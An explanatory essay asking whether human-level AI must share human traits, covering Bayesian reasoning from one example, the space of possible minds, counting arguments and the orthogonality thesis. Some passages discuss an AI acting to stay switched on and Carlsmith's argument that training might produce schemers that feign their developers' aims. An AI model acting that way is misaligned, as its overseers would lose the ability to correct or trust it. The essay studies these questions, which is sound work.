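# Must human-level AI resemble humans?

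## What does it mean for an AI to resemble humans?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the range of intellectual work people can do, whatever its inner workings. A person who can keep accounts, argue a legal case and learn Portuguese also gets tired, hungry, bored and sometimes ashamed. A machine with the same abilities might or might not share these traits. Some of them may come with general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of fields, including new ones. Others may come only from being an animal with a particular ancestry. It is hard to tell from people alone which traits come from which, because every person has both the intelligence and the ancestry.

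The phrase "resembles humans" can refer to what an AI knows or to what it wants. *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report by the British mathematician Alan Turing, describes a way to make a thinking machine by replacing every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras for eyes and microphones for ears. The machine could roam the countryside and find things out for itself. Turing judged this plan too slow and impracticable, and preferred to start with a "brain" that had little or no body and try it on games, languages and mathematics. He also remarked that even the machine with a full body would have no contact with food, sex, sport and much else that interests people. A machine that never eats might still learn a great deal about food from people who do, and today's chatbots can discuss recipes at length, but knowing about food is different from wanting it.

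### Four kinds of resemblance

A machine resembles humans in its abilities if it succeeds and fails at about the same tasks as they do. It resembles them in its concepts if it sorts the world into similar categories, so that something in its workings corresponds to "chair" or "promise". It resembles them in its drives if it has similar lasting tendencies to seek or avoid things, such as hunger or curiosity. It resembles them in its morals if it treats some acts as wrong and holds back from them even when they would serve its other aims.

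A system can have one of these without another. A dog gets hungry and tired much as its owner does but can't learn accounting. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess as well as the best humans but had none of the ambition that keeps people studying the game for years. Con artists understand trust well enough to exploit it, so a machine could share our concepts and lack our morals. Drives and morals are separate categories because they often conflict in people, as when someone hungry decides not to steal.

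An AI can also match a human ability without sharing the human concepts behind it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) discusses the example of image-recognition programs, which give ordinary photographs the same labels as people do but rely on different distinctions. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person sees a change, yet a program that labelled the original correctly will mislabel the altered version. Critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed experimentally that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see.

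In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish several senses in which writers call AI "alien". An AI may exceed human capabilities, have goals that differ from ours, or produce ideas that people were unlikely to reach but can follow once they see them. People can still describe the difference in each of these cases. The paper is about a stronger possibility, that a language model uses distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Part of its argument is that an idealised model has more possible properties of its internal states than there are finite descriptions to name them, so such distinctions could exist. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are needed to find out whether trained models contain and use any.

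Hunger and boredom are feelings as well as tendencies. An observer can test whether a machine has a drive, in the sense of a lasting tendency, without settling whether the machine feels anything. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018), a professor of cognitive robotics, suggests that aspects of consciousness that occur together in humans could occur separately in an AI. He imagines a machine that is clearly aware of its surroundings but has no emotions and cannot suffer.

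In everyday speech, people say that a car did not want to start, or that a vending machine is thinking about their hot chocolate. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives both as examples of anthropomorphism, attributing human traits to something without evidence that it has them. People don't really believe that the car wants anything. It is harder to tell which human traits a machine has when it can plan and talk, partly because the same behaviour can come from quite different motives.

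An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom illustrates the difference with tax returns. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one out, yet most adults do it, because failing to do so brings trouble that would get in the way of much else they want. An observer who saw only the behaviour might wrongly conclude that humans have an instinct to do it. Observers could make the same mistake about an AI that works to stay switched on, since it might place no value on its own existence and stay on only because it can't finish its task once it is off. Bostrom used the tax example to criticise the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who had called such tendencies "basic drives". The word "drives" suggests an inner urge like those people feel, but the argument for instrumental goals doesn't require an AI to have one.

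### The space of possible minds

To ask which human traits a machine must share, we need some idea of what else a mind could be like. In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman published a paper on the structure of "the space of possible minds", the set of all ways a mind could be built, of which human minds are a small part. He wanted to map this space and thought it fruitless to divide the world into things with minds and things without. He wrote that the space is "not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy" (quoted in Ball, *The Book of Minds*, 2022). It has many internal divisions and many extremes. Chimpanzees, mice, infants and adults from different cultures occupy different places in it, and so do two identical computers that run different programs.

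*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes Sloman's proposal to study minds at two levels. One task was to survey what different minds can do, including things that happen inwardly, such as recognising a face. The other was to find out which mechanisms produce those abilities. Sloman's later paper, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, also calls for a study of the requirements that different minds have to meet, or the niches they occupy. An animal has to find energy, avoid injury and survive the night, whereas a computer in a data centre has different requirements. Some of the animal's traits, such as tiredness and hunger, presumably help it meet its own.

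Shanahan used Sloman's phrase "the space of possible minds" to cover the minds that evolved on Earth, any that evolved elsewhere, those that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. He asked how consciousness is distributed across this space, and whether a sufficiently intelligent mind has to be conscious (he tended to think not). We can similarly ask whether every mind with general intelligence would have shame or sleep, or only those in the human part of the space.

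Human minds seem to occupy a small part of the space of possible minds. Bostrom describes them as a tight cluster, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. Their personalities seem vastly different to us because we have only compared humans with other humans, but their brains have the same layered cortex and types of neuron. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, similarly depicted all of humanity as a tiny circle on a huge map of possible minds.

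It is less clear how much follows from the size of the space of possible minds. Yampolskiy offers a proof that the space is infinite. A mind whose favourite number is N can be copied and the copy's favourite number changed to N + 1, and this can be repeated without end. The proof works if a single fact is enough to distinguish two minds, but every mind in that series could be as human as the one before it. Engineers do not pick designs at random, so we cannot infer from the number of possible minds what the minds they build will be like.

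### What "human-level" leaves open

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is a scale of intelligence with mice below humans and superintelligent machines above, as the term "human-level" suggests. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. Both ranges are enormous, and nobody has a principled way to weigh their parts against each other. One researcher could list every type of task, assign weights and compute that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, while another could choose different weights with about as much justification and get a very different number.

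Even if intelligence could be measured on a scale, a machine could reach the human level with a different mixture of strengths and weaknesses from ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that everyone who climbs a mountain passes the three-quarter mark, but not necessarily by the same path. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us and "strange" to the degree that it does not. Familiarity can be outward, when a system acts like us on intellectual tasks, or inward, when it does so by the same mechanisms. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and octopuses are more familiar than any AI because, like us, they have to find food and mates.

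Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go along with other abilities, but researchers established that correlation only in humans. It need not hold in a machine, so a model's score may not be evidence that it has those other abilities. The same caution applies to traits that are not abilities, such as sleep. Every human who can do mathematics also sleeps, but that correlation need not hold in a machine either.

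There is a limit, though, to how strange the abilities of a human-level AI could be, because a system that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work cannot have very large gaps within that range. It could still be far better than people at much of that work, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to go on combining superhuman performance with lapses that few people would make. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, points out that an AI could become very useful or very dangerous without being human-level, since it only has to surpass enough human capabilities, not match them all.

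### Where a shared trait could come from

Suppose a human-level AI gets something like tired, making more mistakes after long work and recovering after a break. It may have learned this from humans, who write that they are worn out at the end of a long day and write more sloppily then. Its designers may have added the tiredness deliberately, as a toymaker might build a robot companion that yawns at bedtime. Or any capable mind may need something like tiredness, for instance if every system that keeps learning has to stop now and then to organize its memories.

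These explanations lead to different predictions. If the AI learned tiredness from people, a machine that had no human examples should lack it. If designers put it in, other designers can leave it out. It should appear in every general intelligence only if capable minds need it. This is why arguments on the subject so often concern an AI built from scratch, meaning one that is not copied from a brain and does not learn from human behaviour or writing. Such a machine could not have picked up its human traits from us, so any that its designers did not choose would need another explanation.

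A trait can also be useful to many minds without being necessary for all of them. Bostrom thinks it would not be very surprising if an intelligent alien cared about food, temperature, injury and its offspring, because it would have evolved too. An artificial mind need not care about any of those things for their own sake. So even a trait found in every evolved animal on every planet might be a requirement of evolved life and have little to do with intelligence.

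Bostrom similarly lists three ways to predict the motives of an AI far more intelligent than people. If its designers can give it a particular goal, it will predictably pursue that goal. If they make it from a human template, for instance by copying a brain in detail into a computer, it may inherit that person's motives, although Bostrom warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Finally, some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that one can expect an AI to have them without knowing its final goal. Bostrom emphasizes this last route because he defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

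The match with the explanations of tiredness is close but not exact. Bostrom's list covers only motives, and a mind could need rest in order to work without pursuing rest as a goal. His example of inheritance is a copied brain, but language models have since made a looser kind of inheritance common. They learn from what people wrote, though little of their machinery comes from the human brain. The prediction from design also depends on designers getting what they intend. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", because developers produce it by repeating one simple optimisation step on a vast amount of computing power. He says the results sometimes surprise them.

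### How machines learn

One of the two training methods that matter most here is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted slightly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. DQN, a program from the company DeepMind, learned to play Atari video games this way. It estimates Q(s, a), the points it can expect to collect from now on if it makes move a when the screen shows s. After each move, the training procedure shifts that estimate a little towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where r is the number of points just won, s′ is the new screen, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best next move, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. Shanahan ran DQN in a laboratory at Imperial College London and watched the gunship in *Space Invaders* flicker about for hours, "being utterly useless", before it became very good.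 DQN learned without being shown how humans play, and nothing in the procedure requires hunger or pride. The reward guides the adjustments, but whether a trained system ends up pursuing it is a separate question.

A language model first learns from human text, in a stage called pretraining. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure then raises the probability of what the author wrote. Over an enormous quantity of text, the model learns whatever helps it predict, including how people express themselves when they are tired, jealous or ashamed. Developers then train it further to make it a useful assistant, much of it through reinforcement learning. Pachocki describes a common form, in which an evaluator, usually another AI, checks the model's actions against a written statement of how it should behave and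 rewards it accordingly. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, whose account Pierucci and colleagues summarise, describe pretraining as teaching the model to simulate a great many characters, and the later training as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant.

Language models therefore have two sources of human traits, the text they learn from and their developers. But Pachocki warns that we can't assume an AI holds to human principles by default, and that a model whose thoughts seem well-intentioned can learn to bend those principles if enough further training pushes it towards very hard objectives. When a language model writes that it is bored, this is weak evidence about what minds in general are like, because bored people wrote some of the text it learned from.

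## How much can we learn from one example of general intelligence?

Humans are the only general intelligence that arose without human help. The roughly eight billion people alive inherited most of the traits they share from the same ancestors, so they count as a single case when we ask which traits come with general intelligence. This makes it hard to infer what all general intelligences are like, a difficulty called the single-data-point problem. We have met no alien civilisations, so we cannot check whether other general intelligences also sleep, make paintings and feel ashamed.

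One case is still some evidence, and with a few simplifying assumptions we can work out how much.

### One case in numbers

Suppose we are considering two hypotheses about some trait. On the universal hypothesis, every general intelligence has it. On the one-in-ten hypothesis, only a tenth of them do. We start out thinking these equally likely. Then we examine one general intelligence, picked at random, and find that it has the trait. The chance of this was 1 on the universal hypothesis and 0.1 on the one-in-ten hypothesis. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the universal hypothesis a new probability of

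(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

One observation therefore raises the probability of the universal hypothesis from 50% to about 91%. The odds start at 1 to 1, and we multiply them by ten because the observation was ten times as likely under that hypothesis, which gives 10 to 1. Another independent case with the trait would bring the odds to 100 to 1, or about 99%. A single case without the trait would refute the hypothesis.

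We can learn this much from one observation partly because of the alternative we chose. If the rival hypothesis were that 90% of general intelligences have the trait, the same observation would raise the probability that all of them have it only from 50% to about 53%. One example is therefore decent evidence that a trait is not very rare among general intelligences, but it hardly helps us tell whether all of them must have the trait or most of them just happen to have it.

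The starting odds matter too. Humans are the only living primates with a chin. By the same arithmetic, this fact increases tenfold the odds that every general intelligence has a chin. Nobody believes they all do, because nobody would have started at 50%. Someone who started at one in a million should end up at about one in a hundred thousand.

The calculation also depends on where the trait came from. Our ancestors slept long before any of them had general intelligence, and even fruit flies sleep, so we would expect humans to sleep whether or not general intelligence requires it. Observing that humans sleep therefore multiplies the odds by about 1, and the figure stays at 50%. We do learn that a mind can have general intelligence and still sleep, and that our lineage did not soon stop sleeping once it became intelligent, but neither fact shows that intelligent minds need sleep.

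Art is a better candidate, because it is recent and perhaps unique to humans. We can't explain it as something we inherited from ancestors without general intelligence, so the figure could move some way towards 91%, though it probably shouldn't go all the way. Humans are unusual in several ways besides intelligence, including having long childhoods and living among many people they aren't related to. If art grew out of one of those, a general intelligence that had no childhood and lived alone might never make any.

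### Why the observer matters

Humans are not a randomly chosen example of general intelligence, because only a fairly intelligent species could study the question. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines how this affects a well-known argument about AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers can probably do it too. But evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Shulman and Bostrom compare a scenario in which human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life to one in which it develops on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both scenarios, everyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did, because otherwise they would not be there to ask. This is called an observation selection effect.

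Whether our existence is then any evidence depends on an unsettled dispute about how observers should reason. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a story in which God tosses a fair coin, creating ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in some suitable group. All ten people would see a low room number but only 1% of the thousand would, so you should think heads a hundred times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see your room number, you should therefore think tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because it produces a hundred times as many people. Your room number exactly cancels that advantage,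 so you should think heads and tails equally likely.

The two approaches lead to very different conclusions about evolution. If we use self-sampling alone, and the group is evolved intelligent beings, our existence does not help us choose between the scenarios. If we add self-indication, the scenario with easy intelligence becomes 10^1000 times as likely as the other, assuming they were equally likely to begin with. Shulman and Bostrom remark that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion about the world from almost no observation of it.

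Traits that our existence did not require are easier to reason about. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers like us and that it exists on all of them. Bats on Earth echolocate, and humans could presumably have evolved without them. On the Self-Sampling Assumption, we should now consider the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first. We can't reason this way about nervous systems, because creatures without them would not have been around to ask how common they are. This is why Shulman and Bostrom look at octopuses and crows, whose intelligence evolved largely apart from ours.

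The 91% figure likewise depends on treating humans as a random sample from some group, and the result applies only to that group. Until people built thinking machines, anyone who could ask about general intelligence had evolved. Humans might therefore be a fair sample of evolved general intelligences, but not of a group that also includes machines. So even where the calculation works, it mostly supports conclusions about aliens rather than about AI.

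General intelligence may have evolved elsewhere in the universe, but we can't learn from other cases until we observe one. Since 1983, many writers have used the physicist Brandon Carter's hard-steps model to argue that evolution was very unlikely to produce beings like us and that such beings are exceedingly rare elsewhere. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) defends an alternative in which the evolution of humans or something like them was more predictable, though *Homo sapiens* in particular was not inevitable. If that is right, the universe may contain many independent cases of general intelligence.

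### The same problem for the origin of life

Astronomers have worked out the mathematics of a very similar question. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, and many scientists have taken this as a sign that life starts easily. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) examined how strongly the early start supports that conclusion.

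They assume that life on a habitable planet has a constant chance λ of starting per unit of time, so the probability that it has started by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Evolution then took billions of years to produce intelligent observers on Earth. If it generally needs that long, we could not have found ourselves on a planet of Earth's age where life began late. The relevant evidence is therefore how early life began within the window that left enough time for us to evolve. If life began within the first E years of a window W years long, such an early start is roughly W/E times as likely when life starts easily as when life is extremely rare.

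On an optimistic reading of the record, life began within the first 0.2 billion years of a 3-billion-year window, giving a ratio of 15. On a conservative reading, it took up to 0.8 billion years of a 0.9-billion-year window, giving a ratio of about 1.1, which is practically no evidence. By one common convention, a ratio below ten gives no strong reason to prefer either hypothesis.

With evidence this weak, the conclusion depends mostly on the starting assumptions. Spiegel and Turner tried several ways of being undecided about λ. If we treat all values of λ from zero up to some large maximum as equally likely, we will conclude that life starts easily. If we instead treat all average waiting times, 1/λ, as equally likely, we will conclude that it is rare. Both assumptions sound neutral, but the data barely affect either conclusion. Spiegel and Turner prefer to spread belief evenly over orders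 of magnitude, and then the data do matter. Even so, the optimistic reading leaves a 12% chance that λ is below one per billion years, and a larger chance if we allow for smaller values of λ at the outset.

Finding life on Mars that had begun independently would help far more. It would be another case, and one free of the selection effect, because our existence requires life on Earth but not on Mars.

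Better information about the one case can also help. Kipping's *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) finds that the odds favouring a fast origin of life over a slow one are at least T/2t, where T is the total lifespan of Earth's biosphere, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time before the first evidence of life. Based on fossils 3.7 billion years old, t is 0.7 billion years and the odds are nearly 4 to 1. If the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago, as a recent genetic study estimates, t falls to 0.2 billion years and the odds rise to 13 to 1. Kipping cautions that this date may not survive scrutiny, and that planets like Earth may be rare. We can learn less from the late arrival of intelligence. Kipping's *An objective Bayesian analysis of life's early start and our late arrival* (2020) estimated the odds that intelligence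 is rare at only 3 to 2.

Knowing when a human trait appeared is useful for a similar reason. Finding out whether it came before or after general intelligence can decide whether the human case is evidence at all, whereas we would learn nothing new about whether humans sleep by surveying another million people.

### The number of possible minds

People tend to fill in the missing cases with imagined ones, which mostly resemble themselves. *Imagining the Alien* (Djorgovski, 2025) collects examples from Greek gods to Hollywood. In 1835 the newspaper *The Sun* reported that astronomers had discovered inhabitants on the Moon, and described them as humans with fur and bat-like wings. A century later, the covers of pulp magazines showed alien monsters attracted to human women.

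Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, warns against predicting what an AI will do by imagining oneself in its place, because the answer will usually be too human. He considers "What will AIs be like?" a trick question, because AIs are not a natural group in the way that humans are. The term "artificial intelligence" covers nearly every way a mind could work other than the human one, which he compares to having a word for everything that isn't a duck.

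Yudkowsky then argues from the number of possible minds. Even if we count only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, there are about two to the trillionth power possible specifications, because each bit has two possible values. A claim that all minds do something therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does something has that many chances to be true. He concludes that we should resist saying that all minds do a thing or that none do. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, repeats the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, but allows that most minds might still share some property.

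The number of possible minds is a good warning to anyone who thinks that a human-level AI must have some human trait, since a single exception would prove them wrong. But having many chances to be false does not make a claim likely to be false. The claim that every whole number above 1 is either a prime or a product of primes has infinitely many chances to fail and never does, because it follows from what whole numbers are. Some claims about minds might hold for similar reasons. For example, no mind that fits into a trillion bits can remember two trillion random digits. If general intelligence required something like rest or curiosity, there would be no exceptions, however many minds were possible. Yudkowsky restricts his claim to logically consistent properties, and says that we should look at how a mind's particular makeup causes what it does. We need to do that for each trait to find out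 which claims about minds hold without exception.

The count is even less help with the minds that people will actually build, because engineers do not choose designs at random.

### Why a count is not a probability

Much of the debate about this kind of reasoning concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a report that very many goals would lead an AI to scheme and still score well in training, while an AI that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to score well. By this reasoning, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. This is a counting argument, which treats an outcome as likely because more possibilities lead to it. A similar argument would imply that an AI is very unlikely to have human traits, since few possible minds have them.

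Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. Caballero and colleagues had trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network saw only 992 examples. The number of functions that fit all 992 examples has over 430 million digits, and almost all of them get most other sums wrong. If counting functions were a good way to predict what a network learns, the trained network should fail at nearly all new sums, but such networks do generalise to them.

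Networks can learn the wrong function. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that got nearly all their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. The internal settings of these networks were often similar to those of networks that did well on new examples. Ordinary training avoids the bad networks, so it does not pick at random from everything that fits the training examples.

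Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all possible outcomes as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. We could say that a thing either happens or doesn't, and give everything a 50% chance. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses the example of Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and we draw a random straight line across the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random on the edge, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the line.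 "A random mind" is undefined in the same way, because we would get different minds by picking at random from computer programs, brain wirings or lists of goals.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to those of creationists, who count the possible proteins, point out that hardly any of them work, and conclude that nature could not have found the ones that do. Nature would have struggled to find them by picking proteins at random, but evolution does not search that way.

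Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and others defended counting in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay. They think the parody fails because it counts functions, and that its failure doesn't rule out counting the settings of a network's many adjustable numbers. Different settings can compute the same function. A simple function requires particular values for only some of the numbers and leaves the rest free, so far more settings produce it than produce a complicated one. If we count settings, simple rules such as addition have a large advantage, and we should expect networks to generalise.

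The defenders also argue that, even with a better count, most of the settings that do well in training produce goals people would not want. A critic in the same discussion answered that this argument would also rule out things that training routinely achieves. For instance, assistants follow instructions in many languages, although most of the examples that taught them to follow instructions were in English.

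The defenders seem to be right that the parody does not refute every counting argument. But their repaired version relies on facts about how networks represent functions and how training adjusts those networks, so it is no longer an argument from the size of the space of possible minds. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, which gives substantial weight to scheming unless we have some further reason to think training would avoid it. That is sensible for someone who knows nothing about training, but we know at least something about it, including the important fact that language models learn from human writing.

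According to the discussion under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, only a tiny share of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Most would produce blobs of brain. Yet mice, dogs and crows all have legs, because evolution selected for them. A human trait could similarly be very rare among possible minds but common among the ones that people build. The essay still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how developers train a system.

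### Humans as evidence of how values form

We can also use the human case to study how people come to have their values, without first asking whether every mind would share them. Many people, for example, care deeply about a particular football club. Their genes can't specify the club, so they must have learned this attachment through some process that built on cruder likes and dislikes and the experience of watching matches. We know such a process exists because these supporters exist, but we have no similar evidence for a hypothetical machine that somebody hopes will care about people.

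Evolution produced general intelligence once, but billions of people have each learned what to care about within a lifetime, in different families and with different experiences. This gives us a much larger sample for studying how people come to care about things, and the differences let us test explanations. For example, equal power may be part of the reason people treat each other decently, but it can't be the only reason. Parents have almost complete power over a baby and usually love it, and many people look after animals that can neither help nor harm them. This weakens the argument that a far more powerful AI would have no reason to treat people decently.

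Parental love may in turn depend on instincts that evolution gave us and would not give a machine. This objection is fair, but it concerns where the instincts came from, not how they work. Engineers might be able to copy the mechanism without repeating the evolution, just as the Wright brothers built a plane without breeding birds. We still can't learn from the billions of people how a learner with different machinery would turn out. They all have human brains with much the same built-in rewards, so for that question they count as only one example.

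The roboticist Rodney Brooks also compares AI with flight. People often tell him that an AI need not imitate humans, since aeroplanes don't imitate birds. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II*, Brooks accepts that human-level intelligence may not need to work much like ours, but notes that "for now at least, it is the only model we have". The Wright brothers did learn from birds, and engineers still do. Aeroplanes fly faster and further than birds, but they can't take off from the ground and perch in a tall tree.

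Brooks also gives a practical reason to expect some resemblance. A robot that looks after an old man at home for ten or twenty years would have to follow his roundabout attempts to name things he has forgotten, and decide whether to tell his children about an accident he wants to keep private. Brooks thinks people would not let such machines into their lives if they could not understand them or feel any empathy with them. This gives designers a reason to add human traits, or at least the appearance of them, but only to machines that people have to live with.

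### Are language models a second example?

The single-data-point problem would be less serious if we already had another case. Djorgovski thinks that with AI we may have created an "effectively alien intelligence" on our own planet. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) takes a similar view of language models in *The space of minds*. He describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space, and calls language models humanity's "first contact" with another kind of intelligence, because very different pressures shaped them. But he adds that the contact is muddled, since the models learn from human writing and so are still rooted in animal intelligence.

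Suppose we again give the universal and one-in-ten hypotheses even odds, and then find that a language model has the trait. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that any model would pick up the trait from human text, whatever general intelligence requires. On the one-in-ten hypothesis, the chance of seeing the trait is then 0.8 plus a tenth of the remaining 0.2, or 0.82. Seeing it therefore raises the probability of the universal hypothesis from 50% to only about 55%, compared with 91% for an independent case. Human text weakens the evidence here, as shared ancestry did in the sleep example. The 80% is invented, and the right figure might be much lower for a trait that hardly shows in writing, which would make the model better evidence.

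A model that lacked a human trait would be more informative than one that had it. Nearly everyone whose writing the model learned from got hungry, and many of them wrote about it. If a model can do a wide range of intellectual work but doesn't seek food, even if it writes about being hungry, its training can't easily explain the absence. That model would be a counterexample to the idea that general intelligence requires hunger.

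Each new model adds little independent evidence, because developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods. A hundred chatbots that all express a fear of death are closer to one observation than to a hundred. A machine that learned without human examples would be much better evidence, but so far such programs, including the Atari player DQN, have had narrow abilities. A trait they lack might still turn out to be necessary for a more general mind.

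## Could a highly intelligent mind have a single simple goal?

People want many things. A mathematician may want to prove a theorem, get home for dinner and see her sister happily married, and becoming more intelligent will not reduce these to one goal. But a highly intelligent AI might have only one final goal. Bostrom imagines an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He also imagines one that calculates the digits of pi forever, and one that makes as many paperclips as it can throughout the part of the universe it could ever reach.

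The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to work by Bostrom in 2003. In the usual story, the machine is capable enough to convert the whole planet, including people, into paperclips. That outcome requires a great deal of power as well as a strange goal, and it is unclear whether anything that intelligent could care only about paperclips.

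Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a highly intelligent mind could have a single simple goal. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that nearly every point on it represents a possible agent. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or enough processing power for the goal to guide its decisions. A mind that could alter itself, and that urgently wanted to be stupid, might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom calls these limits weak. Lincoln Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, replies that at least two of them seem strong. But limits on memory and processing power mainly rule out simple minds with complicated goals, whereas the paperclip maximiser is an intelligent mind with a simple goal.

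The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving an AI a particular goal may still be hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers who move from the claim that an AI could have almost any goal to the claim that there is a substantial chance it will be unfriendly. The fact that an unfriendly AI is possible tells us little about how likely it is.

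### Choosing by expected utility

The thesis seems to follow from the standard model of rational choice. An agent considers the plans open to it, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to each outcome, and gives every outcome a number, its utility, for how much the agent values it. It then picks the plan with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is a plan, o is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability that the plan leads to that outcome, U(o) is the utility of the outcome, and Σ means the sum over all possible outcomes. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, observe that AI researchers have traditionally taken this model for granted. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that engineers build optimising machines and then give them objectives.

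Evidence can improve the probabilities in this formula, but the formula allows any U. Suppose a planning program runs a small workshop and has to decide what to do that day, given the following beliefs.

| Plan | What might happen | Probability | Paperclips made | Wheelchairs repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make paperclips | The wire-bending machine runs all day | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Make paperclips | The machine jams | 0.1 | 200 | 0 |
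| Repair wheelchairs | The spare parts arrive | 0.5 | 40 | 8 |
| Repair wheelchairs | The spare parts don't arrive | 0.5 | 40 | 2 |

The program can choose different actions with the same planner and the same beliefs if its utility function changes. If utility is the number of paperclips, making paperclips scores 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 200 = 920 and repairing wheelchairs scores 40, so the program makes paperclips. If utility is the number of wheelchairs repaired, making paperclips scores 0 and repairing wheelchairs scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, so the program repairs wheelchairs.

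A more intelligent version of the program inspects the wire-bending machine, finds a worn gear and works out that the chance of a jam is really 60%, which lowers the score for paperclips to 520. It also thinks of a plan that nobody had listed, which is to spend an hour replacing the gear and then make 900 paperclips for certain. A program that counts paperclips will now choose this plan. Greater intelligence has improved the program's beliefs and options, but it has not given the program a reason to count wheelchairs instead of paperclips.

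Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, partly using AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal learner and planner. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, but its definition is exact and leaves open what it will maximise. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* notes that a variant called AIXI-tl can have goals only about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to give it a goal about how many diamonds exist in the world. This doesn't refute the thesis, which requires only that some design exists for each goal, but it means a particular design may not suit every goal.

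Designs that need impossible amounts of computing power are fairly weak evidence about real machines, so Arbital also offers an argument from bribery. Suppose rich aliens promised us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. People would open mines, study metallurgy and become extremely good at making paperclips. We would still grow and eat food, since starving people make no paperclips. None of this thinking would be harder than usual just because it was about paperclips. So, the argument goes, there could be an agent that is just as good at making paperclips and does it without being paid. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares make the same argument with tiny titanium cubes in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that any mind that could work out how to make the cubes for money contains the necessary calculations,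 and that another mind could have those calculations connected directly to its actions.

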